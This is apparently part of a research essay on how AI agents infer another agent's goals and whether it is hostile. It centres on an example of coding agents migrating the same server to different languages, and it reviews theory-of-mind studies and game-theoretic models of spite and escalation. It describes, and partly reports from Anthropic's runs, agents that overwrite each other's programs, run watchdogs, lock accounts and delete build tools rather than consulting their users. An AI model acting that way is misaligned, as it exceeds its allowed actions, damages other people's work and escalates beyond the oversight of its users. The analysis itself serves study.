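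Across five sets of test questions about people's beliefs, goals and actions, AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly, while GPT-4o, the language model it uses, scored 63.4% on its own. The gap was widest on MMToM-QA, which describes a person searching a house for an object. AutoToM scored 75.5% there and GPT-4o scored 44%. When the researchers specified the mental model by hand, the average rose to 82.7%, so automating that step lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. A version that considered only the last moment of each story was much less accurate. A version that always considered every moment was also less accurate than the full system, apparently because irrelevant details interfered.

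Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses and estimates likelihoods poorly when several hypotheses are similar. A rival task and sabotage are similar hypotheses, because both predict that the program will disappear.

AutoToM decides when to stop by measuring its uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more answers. In the deployment example, entropy is about 0.12 with two explanations and about 0.59 with three, so the version that leaves out the rival task looks better. A confident answer shows that the other hypotheses on the list fit badly, but it is no evidence that the list is complete.

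*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method, thought-tracing, which tracks a person's mental state as a story unfolds. The language model first writes four hypotheses about that state in plain language. After each event, it updates them and rates how likely the person's latest action would be under each, choosing from six options that range from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The method uses these ratings to weight the hypotheses. When a few hold most of the weight, it drops weak ones and copies strong ones. If the remaining hypotheses become too similar, it rewords them.

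On ParaphrasedToMi, a set of questions about who believes what, thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's score from 59.5% to 76%. The results for goals were much weaker. On the goal questions in MMToM-QA, thought-tracing alone lowered the scores of all four models Kim and colleagues tested. GPT-4o fell from 39.8% to 37.8%, a difference of about two questions, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 42.9% to 27.6%. When the models also reasoned step by step before answering, three of the four scored higher than they had originally. The researchers found that many errors came from guessing that a person wanted an object they kept coming across while searching. Someone who sees an object repeatedly and keeps looking probably wants something else.

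The Rust agent could make a similar error. Because its program disappears each time, it might suppose that the other agent is targeting the Rust program, when that agent wants a working TypeScript backend and the Rust program is merely in the way.

Kim and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. On ParaphrasedToMi, scores fell by 13 to 20 points when the model no longer inferred what the person could see, but by only 2 to 4 points when it stopped weighting the hypotheses. Knowing what the other party has noticed seems to matter more than weighting the hypotheses, at least in stories built around false beliefs. This supports asking early whether the TypeScript agent knows that a Rust agent exists.

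Both methods answer questions about people in short written stories, where someone has already selected the relevant facts. An agent on a server has to find those facts itself. The models in these tests are also a generation or more old, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

### Inferring intentions from what agents say

Agents sometimes have to interpret messages as well as actions. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) adapted natural language inference, a standard task in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another. In their version, called attributional natural language inference, the model first chooses the intention that best explains what another agent has said, then works out what follows from the statements and that intention together.

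They tested it with a party game for six players. Five receive the same secret word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a related one, such as "apple". No one, including the spy, knows who the spy is. Each player describes their word in a sentence without lying, and then everyone votes to eliminate a suspect. The spy wins if they survive until only two players remain, or if the vote is tied for three rounds in a row.

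The researchers built three kinds of player on each of four language models. The first reasoned only from the words, the second also inferred the other players' roles, and the third did this with the help of a theorem prover, a program that checks whether conclusions follow logically. In a tournament between the three kinds, they won 9.58%, 13.75% and 17.08% of their games as the spy, respectively.

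This order would be expected if inferring intentions helps, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to 23, 33 and 41 wins in 240 games each, and chance could easily produce the gap between neighbouring figures. The players also faced different opponents. As the spy, the simplest player always faced citizens who inferred roles, while the player with the theorem prover never faced citizens as well equipped as itself. A separate contest avoided this problem by using GPT-4o-mini for all the citizens. The theorem-prover players again did best, although each model played only 30 games with each kind of player.

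The game also supplies a complete list of hypotheses, since everyone is either a citizen or the spy and there is exactly one spy. Quan and colleagues recognise that reducing intention to two roles leaves out much of what matters in real interactions. An agent that learned to read others from this game would have practised choosing between given explanations, but not noticing that one was missing.

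### Recognising which model is on the other side

Knowing what kind of AI system the other agent is could also help. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, studied "interlocutor awareness", the ability to recognise the identity and characteristics of a conversation partner. They showed a language model a single response by another model, such as a solution to a mathematics problem or a summary of an article, and asked it to choose the other model's family from GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral.

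Models identified their own family best. The researchers report accuracy above 90% for many models, but this may partly reflect a habit of naming their own family. On the mathematics problems, GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 for identifying GPT responses. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. If the nine models in the study each supplied the same number of responses, a model that always answered "GPT" would score about 0.36.

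Other families were harder to identify. Models trained to reason at length did better at identifying them, by 2 to 6.5 percentage points in F1. Familiarity made a larger difference, with accuracy averaging 33.8% when the model that wrote the text had come out before the identifying model's training data ended, and 14.9% when it was newer. Random guessing among the five families would be right 20% of the time. An agent that relied on this ability would do worst with recently released models, which it is increasingly likely to meet.

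Knowing which model the other agent is can still be useful. In a second experiment, one model wrote explanations to help another solve mathematics problems. When Choi and colleagues told the first model which model the solver was, the accuracy of weaker solvers improved by up to 10%, while that of stronger ones hardly changed. The helper apparently adjusted its explanations to the solver's expected ability.

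An agent that identifies the model behind another agent learns about its abilities, but not its purpose. The migrating agents shared a model but not a goal, so the Rust agent could have identified the TypeScript agent's model perfectly and still not have known what it wanted. The Rust agent would, however, have better understood how its rival plans. Faced with a copy of itself, it could ask what instruction would have made it do the same thing. An obvious candidate is that somebody told the other agent to migrate the code to TypeScript.

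### Where the inference goes wrong

When an agent has seen very little, its conclusion depends mostly on its prior. In the deployment example, a single overwrite makes a rival task 52% likely. If the agent had started with a probability of 0.05 for a rival task instead of 0.15, and 0.90 for a fault, the same overwrite would have made a rival task 25% likely. Two reasonable agents with different priors could therefore see the same empty directory and disagree about what had probably happened.

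More observations don't help an observer choose between goals that predict the same behaviour. Baker and colleagues call goal inference an ill-posed problem because the evidence alone doesn't determine the answer. They give the example of a head chef who sends a cook for two eggs, which makes sense for either a frittata or a soufflé. The observer can watch for a later step that only one dish requires, but until then has to treat both as possible.

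Inverse planning can also lead an agent to mistake a rival's errors for hostility if it overestimates the rival's competence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the TypeScript version is safely installed, and the other agent then deletes the leftover Rust files again, gaining nothing. If the Rust agent expects its rivals to be efficient, it might put the chance of this step at 0.02 for an agent with a rival task and 0.6 for a hostile one. Starting from a 75% chance of a rival task and a 25% chance of hostility, it would then put the chance of hostility at about 91%. But language-model agents do repeat steps they have already completed. If the Rust agent put the chance of such a repeat at 0.2 for an agent with a rival task, the two explanations would be equally likely.

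The softmax rule allows for mistakes through β, but the observer has to set β sensibly. The rule also treats mistakes as random, with worse ones less likely. An agent with a faulty script makes the same mistake every time, however bad it is, so the mistake looks intentional to an observer who expects random ones.

An agent has to revise even a sound first interpretation as evidence comes in. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that an agent may give a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping it consistent or updating it when new evidence arrives. They are mainly concerned with agents that work with people, but the Rust agent could fail in the same way. It could sensibly note that a TypeScript migration is probably under way, then respond to the next overwrite as if it had never written the note. Mirsky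 and colleagues propose that the language model suggest interpretations while a separate, explicit record keeps the evidence for each, its uncertainty and its history. Such a record would also let a person see which explanations the agent had considered before it decided that someone meant it harm.

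## Telling incompatible goals from hostility

After three overwrites, the Rust agent in the deployment example estimates that a rival task is three times as likely as hostility, and it needs a different kind of evidence to change that estimate. Expressing what each kind of agent wants as a formula makes it easier to work out what that evidence might be.

### A weight on the other agent's result

Let r_self stand for how well an agent's own task turns out, and r_other for how well the other agent's task turns out. Suppose the agent acts so as to make this sum as large as possible:

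U = r_self + α × r_other.

The weight α describes the agent's attitude to the other agent. If α is zero, the agent is indifferent and won't give anything up to harm the other or to spare it. If α is negative, the agent is hostile, meaning it gains from the other's failure even when that failure doesn't help its own task. If α is positive, the agent has goodwill toward the other. Goals can be incompatible at any value of α, because incompatibility depends only on whether both tasks can succeed.

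*Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) uses a weight of this kind to explain why people in laboratory games often turn down money. Levine calls players altruistic, selfish or spiteful according to whether the weight is positive, zero or negative, and keeps it between −1 and 1, so that nobody cares more about another player's payoff than about their own. Psychologists who study social value orientation (how people trade their own gains against other people's) express the same idea as an angle φ and write the sum as r_self cos φ + r_other sin φ. Dividing by cos φ gives the formula above, with α = tan φ. In 2019, Schwarting and colleagues estimated this angle for human drivers from how they moved in traffic, to help an automated car predict what they would do.

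The formula works only if r_self excludes the other agent's results. Otherwise, if a user tells an agent to make the Rust migration fail, one could count that failure as the agent's own result, set α to zero, and describe a saboteur as indifferent. The size of α also depends on the units, as Levine points out, and a finished Rust migration and a finished TypeScript one have no common unit. But changing the units can't make a negative α positive, so its sign still separates hostility from indifference.

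### Why a direct contest hides hostility

In the purest kind of conflict, one side's gain is always exactly the other's loss, so the two results add up to a fixed total C. Then r_other = C − r_self, and

U = r_self + α(C − r_self) = (1 − α) r_self + αC.

The agent can't change αC, and 1 − α is positive for any α below 1, so its best action is the one that is best for r_self. A hostile agent (α = −0.9), an indifferent rival (α = 0) and an agent with some goodwill (α = 0.5) therefore all rank their options in the same order. If they plan perfectly, an observer can't tell which attitude each one has from its moves, however many it sees.

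Imperfect planning helps an observer detect hostility only a little. Under the softmax rule, the factor 1 − α multiplies β, so hostility makes an agent choose the better move more reliably. With β at 1 and a gap of two units between two moves, a hostile agent with α at −0.5 chooses the better move about 95% of the time, compared with 88% for an indifferent agent. An observer who doesn't already know β can't tell whether such an agent is hostile or just more competent.

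Hostility can also stay hidden when players have few ways to affect one another. Levine examined a market experiment in which players had little opportunity to raise or lower each other's payoffs. He showed that there are equilibria, or stable patterns of play, in which spiteful and selfish players behave identically because the weight they place on each other's payoffs makes no difference. Peaceful conduct in such a setting is therefore not evidence of goodwill.

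Few real conflicts are pure contests, and no two agents in the migration example are in one. Suppose a successful migration is worth 1 to its agent and a failed one 0, and the TypeScript agent can no longer win. If it is indifferent to the other agents, it gets 0 whether Rust or Go wins. If it is hostile to the Rust agent, a Rust victory is worth a negative amount, α, to it, and a Go victory is worth 0. It would therefore help Go against Rust, even though its own migration has already failed.

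### Observations that do separate them

Other informative actions follow from the same formula. Suppose an action costs the agent c, improves its own result by b, and reduces the other's result by h. It is worth taking only if b − c − αh is greater than zero, which is to say when

α < (b − c) / h.

If b is larger than c, an indifferent agent would take the action, so an observer learns very little from the harm. If the action does nothing for the agent's own task, b is zero, and only an agent with a weight below −c/h would take it.

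In the ultimatum game, one of the experiments Levine studied, one player demands a share of $10, and the other either accepts the remainder or rejects the offer, in which case both get nothing. If the first player demands $7, rejecting costs the second player $3 and the first player $7. A second player who cares only about the two payoffs will therefore reject only if the weight they put on the first player's payoff is below −3/7, or about −0.43. Selfish players would accept almost anything, but people frequently reject ungenerous offers. Players met a new opponent in every round, and Levine used only the last of ten rounds, so a rejection could not have won them a better offer later.

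Even so, a rejection may not show a general wish for the other player to lose. Levine also discusses models in which people care about whether they have received a fair amount. Such a player might reject $3 but be happy for the same opponent to earn $7 from somebody else.

The Rust agent can look for a similar sign on the server. Suppose it has a scratch branch, a separate copy of the code for trying things out. No live program uses the branch, so deleting it wouldn't help anyone install TypeScript. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that a hostile agent would delete the branch with probability 0.5, and an agent with a rival task would do so with probability 0.02, perhaps by accident. If the branch disappears, the probability of hostility rises from 25% to about 89%. If it survives, the probability falls to about 15%.

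| What the Rust agent sees next | Chance if the other is hostile | Chance if it has a rival task | Probability of hostility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another overwrite | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% |
| Scratch branch deleted | 0.5 | 0.02 | 89% |
| Scratch branch left alone | 0.5 | 0.98 | 15% |
| Scratch branch deleted, where rivals often tidy up | 0.5 | 0.3 | 36% |
| The other stops when told of the conflict | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3% |
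| The other carries on when told of the conflict | 0.95 | 0.5 | 39% |

A surviving branch changes the estimate less than a deleted one would, because a hostile agent leaves it alone half the time, perhaps because the agent never noticed the branch. But survival is much more likely, since the overall chance of deletion on these figures is only 14%.

The estimate of 89% depends heavily on the 0.02. Coding agents sometimes clean up branches that look abandoned, and if a rival would do this 30% of the time, the deletion raises the probability of hostility only to 36%. The Rust agent could check the other unused branches. Tidying is a good explanation if the Go agent's scratch work is gone too, but a poor one if only the Rust branch is gone.

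An agent that wants only to complete its migration should also spare what isn't in its way. It needs to stop the Rust program from answering requests, but gains nothing by damaging the Rust source code or the tests. It should stop interfering once its own version is installed and safe, though it may keep guarding the server for hours if it expects the Rust agent to reinstall its program. Continued attacks are stronger evidence of hostility after the Rust agent can no longer reinstall anything or has given up.

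Telling the other agent about the conflict can also help show whether it is hostile. The message doesn't change α, but it may change what the agent knows. If the TypeScript agent then stops to ask its user which language to use, it is probably not hostile, because the message gives an agent that wants the Rust migration to fail no reason to stop. Carrying on suggests hostility, but less strongly, because an indifferent agent that reads its instructions narrowly might do the same. A hostile agent could also pretend to stop, so the 3% in the table assumes that the Rust agent can see that the interference has ended.

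### Inferring help and hindrance from movement

Ullman and colleagues built a weight like α into inverse planning. In their model, an agent with a social goal receives a reward equal to ρ times the other agent's expected reward, minus the cost of its own action. The agent is helping if ρ is positive and hindering if ρ is negative. To choose its moves, it has to predict how the other agent will pursue its own goal. An observer works backwards from both agents' movements and can infer help or hindrance without knowing the other agent's goal in advance.

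The researchers showed 20 adults animated scenes of a large and a small agent in a maze containing a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of these. The large agent could push the small one around, and it might want to reach the flower or the tree itself, or to help or hinder the small agent. In one scene, the large agent passes over both the flower and the tree, so at first a viewer can't tell whether it wants one of them or wants to help or hinder the small agent. Then it moves down and blocks the small agent's path. The model penalizes moving ten times as heavily as staying put, so an agent that wanted the flower or the tree would have had no reason to move away from it.

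Across 96 clips, people's judgements had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's predictions, where 1 would be a perfect match. For hindering alone, the correlation was 0.81. A simpler model that used ten visual cues, such as distances and changes in speed, reached 0.77 overall, so inverse planning had a modest advantage on this measure. Cues are still a limited guide to intent, because actions that look quite different can all be help, such as pushing the small agent towards the flower, moving a boulder out of its path and stepping aside. The same action can also have different intentions. On a server, killing another agent's process could be sabotage, or a favour if the process had frozen.

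The maze leaves out some innocent explanations that an agent on a server would need to consider. Ullman and colleagues assume that agents have accurate knowledge of the world, so the large agent never hinders the small one through a well-meant mistake. The inverse-planning observer also chooses from only four goals, so it would probably classify an agent that blocked another for some other reason as a hinderer.

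### Ends, means and side effects

Researchers have also tried to formally define when an agent intends a harm. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good as the one it chose, had the outcome been guaranteed whatever it did. Ward and colleagues developed a related definition in 2024 and applied it to the behaviour of AI agents, including language models.

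Even if the Rust program were going to disappear anyway, the TypeScript agent would still have to install its own version, because otherwise the server would have no TypeScript backend. Wiping out the Rust program is therefore a side effect of the installation. But if the Rust agent were going to lose its access anyway, the TypeScript agent would not need to lock the account. The TypeScript agent therefore intended the lockout.

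This comparison doesn't show whether an agent locks the Rust agent out as a means or as an end, since it intends the lockout either way. Giving each agent its own server would show the difference, because only a hostile agent would still want to lock the Rust agent out. The Rust agent can't arrange that in the middle of a conflict, but researchers could rerun the episode with separate servers and count the remaining lockouts.

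Retaliation and pre-emption are the hardest cases to interpret, because both can involve harm that doesn't visibly help the agent's task. Suppose the Rust agent deletes the TypeScript agent's build scripts after a lockout, to deter another. This is harm as a means, and the expected benefit b in the inequality above is fewer future attacks. A pre-emptive strike has a similar benefit if the agent expects to be attacked. An observer who leaves out these future benefits will take b to be zero and infer a negative α, when the agent may be indifferent to its rival and only trying to protect its work.

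Some details help to distinguish deterrence and self-defence from hostility. Retaliation can deter a rival only if the rival knows what it was for, so an agent that wants to deter has a reason to explain itself. Secret damage that doesn't weaken the rival neither deters it nor protects the agent. But secrecy alone doesn't show hostility. A hidden program that keeps killing a rival's processes protects the agent's own version until someone finds it. An agent acting in self-defence should stop when it no longer expects an attack.

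Retaliation can be an end too. Levine found that a fixed weight could not explain the results of the ultimatum game, so he let each player's weight depend on what they believe about the other player:

weight = (a_self + λ × a_other) / (1 + λ).

Here a_self is the player's own basic attitude, a_other is their belief about the other player's, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that belief matters. Suppose a mildly kind player has a_self at 0.2 and λ at 0.5. Towards someone they believe to be equally kind, their weight is 0.2. Towards someone they believe to be spiteful, with a_other at −0.8, it is about −0.13. The player now wants the other to lose, even though their basic attitude hasn't changed and the belief may be wrong. Levine estimated this pattern in people, and finding out whether language-model agents behave the same way would take separate experiments. If they do, an agent that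 mistakenly believes a rival is spiteful could itself become hostile.

### How well language models recognise hindering

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI models can tell helping from hindering. It has 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 interactions between two people in a simulated household, each told partly in video and partly in text. In one interaction, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica sends him to a cabinet that doesn't contain it. She may have misled him deliberately, or she may have tried to help and been wrong about where it was. To rule out the second explanation, the question includes the premise that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, which implies that she is hindering him.

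People answered 94.4% of the questions about helping and hindering correctly. The best standard model scored 45.6%, where guessing among the three options would give about 33%. Shi and colleagues report that the models often failed to distinguish deliberate hindering from failed attempts to help. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4o an accurate account of the actions, it answered only 53.2% of all the questions correctly, so misperceiving the events was only part of the problem.

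Their own system, LIMP, did better by giving the language model an easier task. They found that a model is much better at producing a lie for someone who wants to hinder than at recognising that someone has lied. LIMP therefore takes each possible explanation, has GPT-4o estimate how likely the person would be to act and speak as they did under it, and combines the estimates with Bayes' rule. It scored 67.7% on helping and hindering and 76.6% overall. Without the inverse-planning step, its overall score fell to 55.3%. The Rust agent could use this approach by working out what it would do if it wanted to ruin a Rust migration, then checking whether the TypeScript agent has done it.

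Newer models score higher, but Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, used a text-only version of the benchmark, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-5.4 scored 75.67% on this benchmark when asked directly, and 64.78% when told to organise its reasoning around what each person observed, believed and wanted. With their full system, which tracks those things outside the model and checks each answer against them, it scored 95.89%.

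A high score like this shows little about a model's understanding. A version of the system that used only hand-written rules, with no language model, scored 93.67%. Qian and colleagues refined those rules by looking at the test questions, though not the answers, and they warn that such benchmarks may overestimate models' ability to reason about minds. Helping and hindering was still one of the full system's weaker areas.

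MuMA-ToM also doesn't distinguish a person who obstructs another only to complete their own task from one who aims to hinder, which is the distinction the Rust agent most needs. Its three social goals are helping, hindering and acting independently.

### How readily language models see malice

A model may recognise malice when asked to choose between explanations but seldom suggest it unprompted. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) studied this with a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The physician stays silent, reports it inside the clinic, goes to the authorities, or tells a newspaper. People and models rated several possible motives on a six-point scale. The motive Wu and Shi call competitive is close to hostility, since its items cover wanting to harm others, humiliate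 them or make them look bad. Separate items cover self-interest.

All the models rated the physician who reported the fraud as less malicious than people did. Gemma 4 12B's ratings were 0.47 to 0.97 points lower across all versions of the story, and four Claude models' ratings were 0.08 to 1.71 points lower when he reported the fraud. Like people, Gemma rated him as more malicious when he went to the press than when he reported privately, so it was not simply ignoring the motive.

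The difference was larger when nobody supplied a list of motives. Wu and Shi gave Gemma a similar story about an insurance employee and asked it to complete a sentence explaining his actions. Across the versions of the story, it named a wish to harm, embarrass or get revenge on his colleagues in 0–1% of its answers, while people named one in 8.5–16.3% of theirs. Adding a sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised the model's rate to 55–93%. Adding a sentence of the same length about moving an armchair instead left it at 0–7%. People did not see the grudge version, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model became more suspicious than a person would have.

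A model might privately attribute malice but avoid saying so because its training discourages the accusation. To test this, Wu and Shi trained probes, simple classifiers that look for a motive in a model's internal activity, and compared their readings with the ratings Gemma gave. They set the scale so that 0 matched texts stating an opposite motive and 1 matched texts stating the motive outright. When the physician reported the fraud inside the clinic, the malice probe read 0.10 and the rating was −0.02. When he went to the authorities, the figures were 0.16 and 0.01. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. The probe could detect malice when the story stated it, reading at least 0.90 when the story said outright that he wanted to harm his colleague.

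The result was different for kind motives. For a report inside the clinic, the probe for duty read 0.69 but the model's rating was 1.18, so the model credited the physician with more duty than the probe detected. If the same thing happens between agents, an agent's generous message about a rival might not accurately reflect how it represents that rival internally. But the probes covered only one model of moderate size, and each can detect only the kind of signal it was trained to find.

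The human ratings can't be treated as the correct answers, because the story doesn't settle why the physician acted, and people may be too ready to suspect a whistleblower. Wu and Shi show that the models' default reading of motives is more charitable than people's, at least for someone who exposes wrongdoing.

### Being a bystander and being a party to the conflict

This charity seems inconsistent with the migration runs, in which every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. One possible explanation is that a model judges motives more harshly when it is a party to a conflict than when it is a bystander. The model had no stake in the physician's story, whereas the Rust agent had lost its work and still had a task to finish. Neither experiment tested this hypothesis.

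The two results may not conflict, since the migrating agents may have thought the obstruction deliberate but not hostile. The experiments also differed in that Wu and Shi asked for a judgement about a person who had done something most people approve of, while the migrating agents spent hours dealing with unknown parties that kept removing their programs. A grudge was enough to make Gemma attribute malice readily, so a long record of losses might have a similar effect on any model that reads it, even if the losses are not its own.

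Researchers could test this with the questionnaire that Lyu and colleagues used language models to score. It asks people to imagine an unpleasant event, such as walking past a group of teenagers who start laughing, and to say why the others acted as they did and how they themselves would respond. Researchers could stop a migration run after the third overwrite and ask the Rust agent the same two questions. Then they could give its complete log to a fresh copy of the model, describe the events as another agent's problem, and ask again. If the Rust agent sees more hostility in the log than the fresh copy does, being a party to the conflict probably matters. If both see the same amount, the record of losses is enough to explain the suspicion.

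## Foreseeing a rival's reaction, and how a misreading escalates

Whatever the Rust agent concludes about the TypeScript agent, it needs to predict how the other agent will respond to its next move. Reinstalling Rust makes sense if the other agent will notice the conflict and stop. It achieves nothing if the other agent will restore the TypeScript version ten minutes later, and it may make matters worse if the other agent takes it for an attack. The response depends partly on what the TypeScript agent believes about the Rust agent.

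### Beliefs about beliefs

The standard model of an agent that can't see its whole situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, revises them after each action and observation, and picks the action with the best expected result. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) points out that this model treats other agents' actions as random noise, so the agent can't learn anything about whoever is causing them. In the paper's interactive POMDP, the agent also assigns probabilities to what the other agent wants, can do and believes.

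They illustrate this with a game in which an agent faces two doors. Opening one gives a payoff of 10, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, gives −100. The agent can also listen for the tiger's growl, which has a payoff of −1 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. If the agent believes a door is safe with probability p, opening it has an expected payoff of 10p − 100(1 − p), which beats the −1 for listening only when p is above 0.9. One growl isn't enough, but two from the same side raise p for the other door to about 97%.

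Suppose a second agent faces the same doors. If it opens one, the tiger's position becomes random again, and the growls the first agent heard before then no longer indicate where the tiger is. Two growls from the same side might therefore justify only 85% confidence. The first agent can listen for the creak of a door, but it does better if it also works out what the second agent has probably heard and now believes, and so whether it is likely to have opened a door. If it treated the second agent as noise, it would trust every growl a little less.

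Beliefs about beliefs could go on forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build them up in levels. At level 0, the Rust agent has beliefs only about the server, and it reinstalls its program each time the program disappears. At level 1, it models the TypeScript agent as a level-0 agent and predicts that it will reinstall TypeScript every time. At level 2, it realises that the TypeScript agent may also expect it to keep reinstalling Rust, and may lock the Rust account before the next attempt. The Rust agent could then leave a message, or lock the TypeScript account first.

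Each added level of reasoning multiplies the computation. If the agent considers M possible models of its rival at every level, planning at level l means solving roughly M^l separate problems. With ten models, that is 10 at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. However deep the agent goes, it can still fail to predict a rival that reasons more deeply. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes a related difficulty, the infinite regress that two people face when each tries to predict the other. Game theorists can avoid the regress by looking for mutually consistent expectations, but there may be several sets of these. When one person holds out a book to another, both could take this as giving it or both could take it as showing it, and consistency alone doesn't determine which.

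The interactive POMDP also assumes that agents can't directly observe or change one another's beliefs. That is reasonable for people, but an AI agent with administrator rights might be able to read or edit the file where a rival keeps its notes.

### What each level is worth

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) had simulated agents that reasoned about each other to different depths compete in four games. Three were versions of rock–paper–scissors. Suppose Alice has mostly played rock. If Bob looks only at her past moves, he plays paper. If Alice foresees this, she plays scissors, which takes first-order theory of mind because she reasons about what Bob expects. If Bob foresees her scissors, he plays rock, which takes second-order theory of mind because he reasons about what Alice thinks he expects.

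In all four games, agents with first- and second-order theory of mind clearly beat opponents that reasoned less deeply, but a third order added comparatively little. Two of the games had five possible moves instead of three, so the small number of options in ordinary rock–paper–scissors can't fully explain why the third order helped so little. The gains also depend on a predictable opponent, because a player who chooses at random in these games breaks even on average, however well the other player reasons.

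In these games, one side can gain only at the other's expense, but De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, found a similar pattern when agents traded. First-order theory of mind helped them make better offers. Second-order agents did better still because they allowed for the competing offers others might make. Further levels brought diminishing returns.

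Deeper reasoning can also make an agent more suspicious. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* simulates trade between a buyer and a seller. A buyer that models the seller learns to disguise what it wants, and a seller that reasons one level deeper expects the disguise and prices cautiously. The seller's scepticism is so broad that a buyer at the next level can do little about it and behaves much like the original deceiver. An honest buyer would presumably meet the same scepticism. A second level of reasoning is therefore probably worth having for the Rust agent and a fourth probably isn't, but the second doesn't guarantee a peaceful outcome.

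### When defence looks like an attack

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied how states misjudge one another. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises his finding that leaders' biases often produce spirals of hostility even when neither side meant any harm at first. One cause is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. For example, a state may install a missile battery purely for defence, but its neighbour can see the missiles without being able to see their purpose.

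Fear can be enough to start a fight between two agents that both prefer peace. Suppose the Rust and TypeScript agents can each hold back and ask their users what to do, or attack by locking the other out. Each agent values the outcome at 3 if both hold back, 2 if only it attacks, 1 if both attack, and 0 if only its rival attacks. Let t be the probability that the other agent will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3t, and attacking is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. Holding back is better only if t is greater than one half. If t is lower, each agent attacks even though it prefers peace to winning.

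Andrew Kydd's Bayesian model of mistrust between states uses this kind of threshold. Each side is unsure whether the other would return its restraint or exploit it, and revises its estimate as it watches the other act. But t depends on the other side's fears as well as its wishes, so a rival that wants peace may still attack because it expects to be attacked.

Here is how that could happen between the two coding agents.

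| Move | What the agent intends | What its rival sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The TypeScript agent installs its build. | To complete its migration. It doesn't know about the Rust agent. | The Rust program has vanished. |
| 2. The Rust agent reinstalls its version and starts a watchdog, a small program that restores Rust whenever it disappears. | To protect its own work. | Every TypeScript build vanishes within seconds. |
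| 3. The TypeScript agent kills the watchdog and blocks the Rust agent from starting another. | To keep a build running long enough to test it. | Someone is targeting the Rust agent's programs and permissions. |
| 4. The Rust agent disables the TypeScript agent's account. | To prevent further attacks. | The TypeScript agent can't log in. |
| 5. A script that the TypeScript agent left running deletes the Rust build tools. | To stop a reinstallation that it could no longer undo. | The attacks continue even after a lockout. |

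The harm grows at almost every step, though neither agent wants the other to fail for its own sake. Anthropic's migrating agents escalated in much the same way. The turning point in this example is the watchdog, which the Rust agent sees as purely defensive because it changes nothing until someone removes the Rust program. The TypeScript agent, which may not know that it has removed anything, sees the watchdog as an automated attack on every build.

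Some invented probabilities show how the Rust agent could go wrong at move 3. Suppose it starts with the 25% chance of hostility from the deployment example. It thinks a hostile agent would kill the watchdog 80% of the time, but an agent only carrying out a migration would do so 10% of the time, because it would have little reason to. Its estimate of the chance of hostility then rises to 73%. If it judges move 5 by the same figures, the estimate reaches 96%.

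But an agent with an ordinary migration task would have good reason to kill a program that keeps deleting its builds. If the Rust agent also puts the chance of such an agent doing so at 0.8, move 3 is no evidence either way and the probability stays at 25%. The whole increase came from judging the rival's move as though the Rust agent had done nothing to provoke it. The TypeScript agent can make the same mistake about move 4. To avoid this mistake, the Rust agent has to ask what the TypeScript agent believes the watchdog is for, which requires second-order reasoning.

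### Accidents and forgiveness

A fight can also start from a mistake, such as an agent deleting the wrong directory. Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study how to respond to mistakes. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For AI agents, cooperating could mean leaving the other agent's files alone. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

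Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for this game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes will always cooperate and earn 3 points each per round. Suppose, though, that each occasionally does the opposite of what it intended, and that the Rust agent defects by mistake. In the next round the TypeScript agent copies that defection, while the Rust agent copies the TypeScript agent's earlier cooperation. They keep taking turns to defect, averaging 2.5 points each per round, until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is as likely to leave them both defecting as to restore cooperation.

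Over a long game, all four combinations of moves come up equally often. Each player cooperates half the time and averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points a round. Making slips rarer delays the decline but doesn't change this long-run average. If each player slips 1% of the time, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds.

A more generous version of tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability g. If g is too high, the partner can profit by defecting. A partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points in the first round, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability 1 − g and loses 3 points, because it gets 0 instead of 3. Defecting therefore doesn't pay as long as

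3(1 − g) ≥ 2,

which means that g can be at most one third. A partner who defected in every round would average 5g + (1 − g), and this stays below 3 as long as g is less than one half, so the limit of one third is the one that matters.

| Average points a round | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a copy of itself, with 1% slips | 2.25 | 2.97 |
| Playing a constant defector, with no slips | 1 | 0.67 |
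| What the constant defector earns | 1 | 2.33 |

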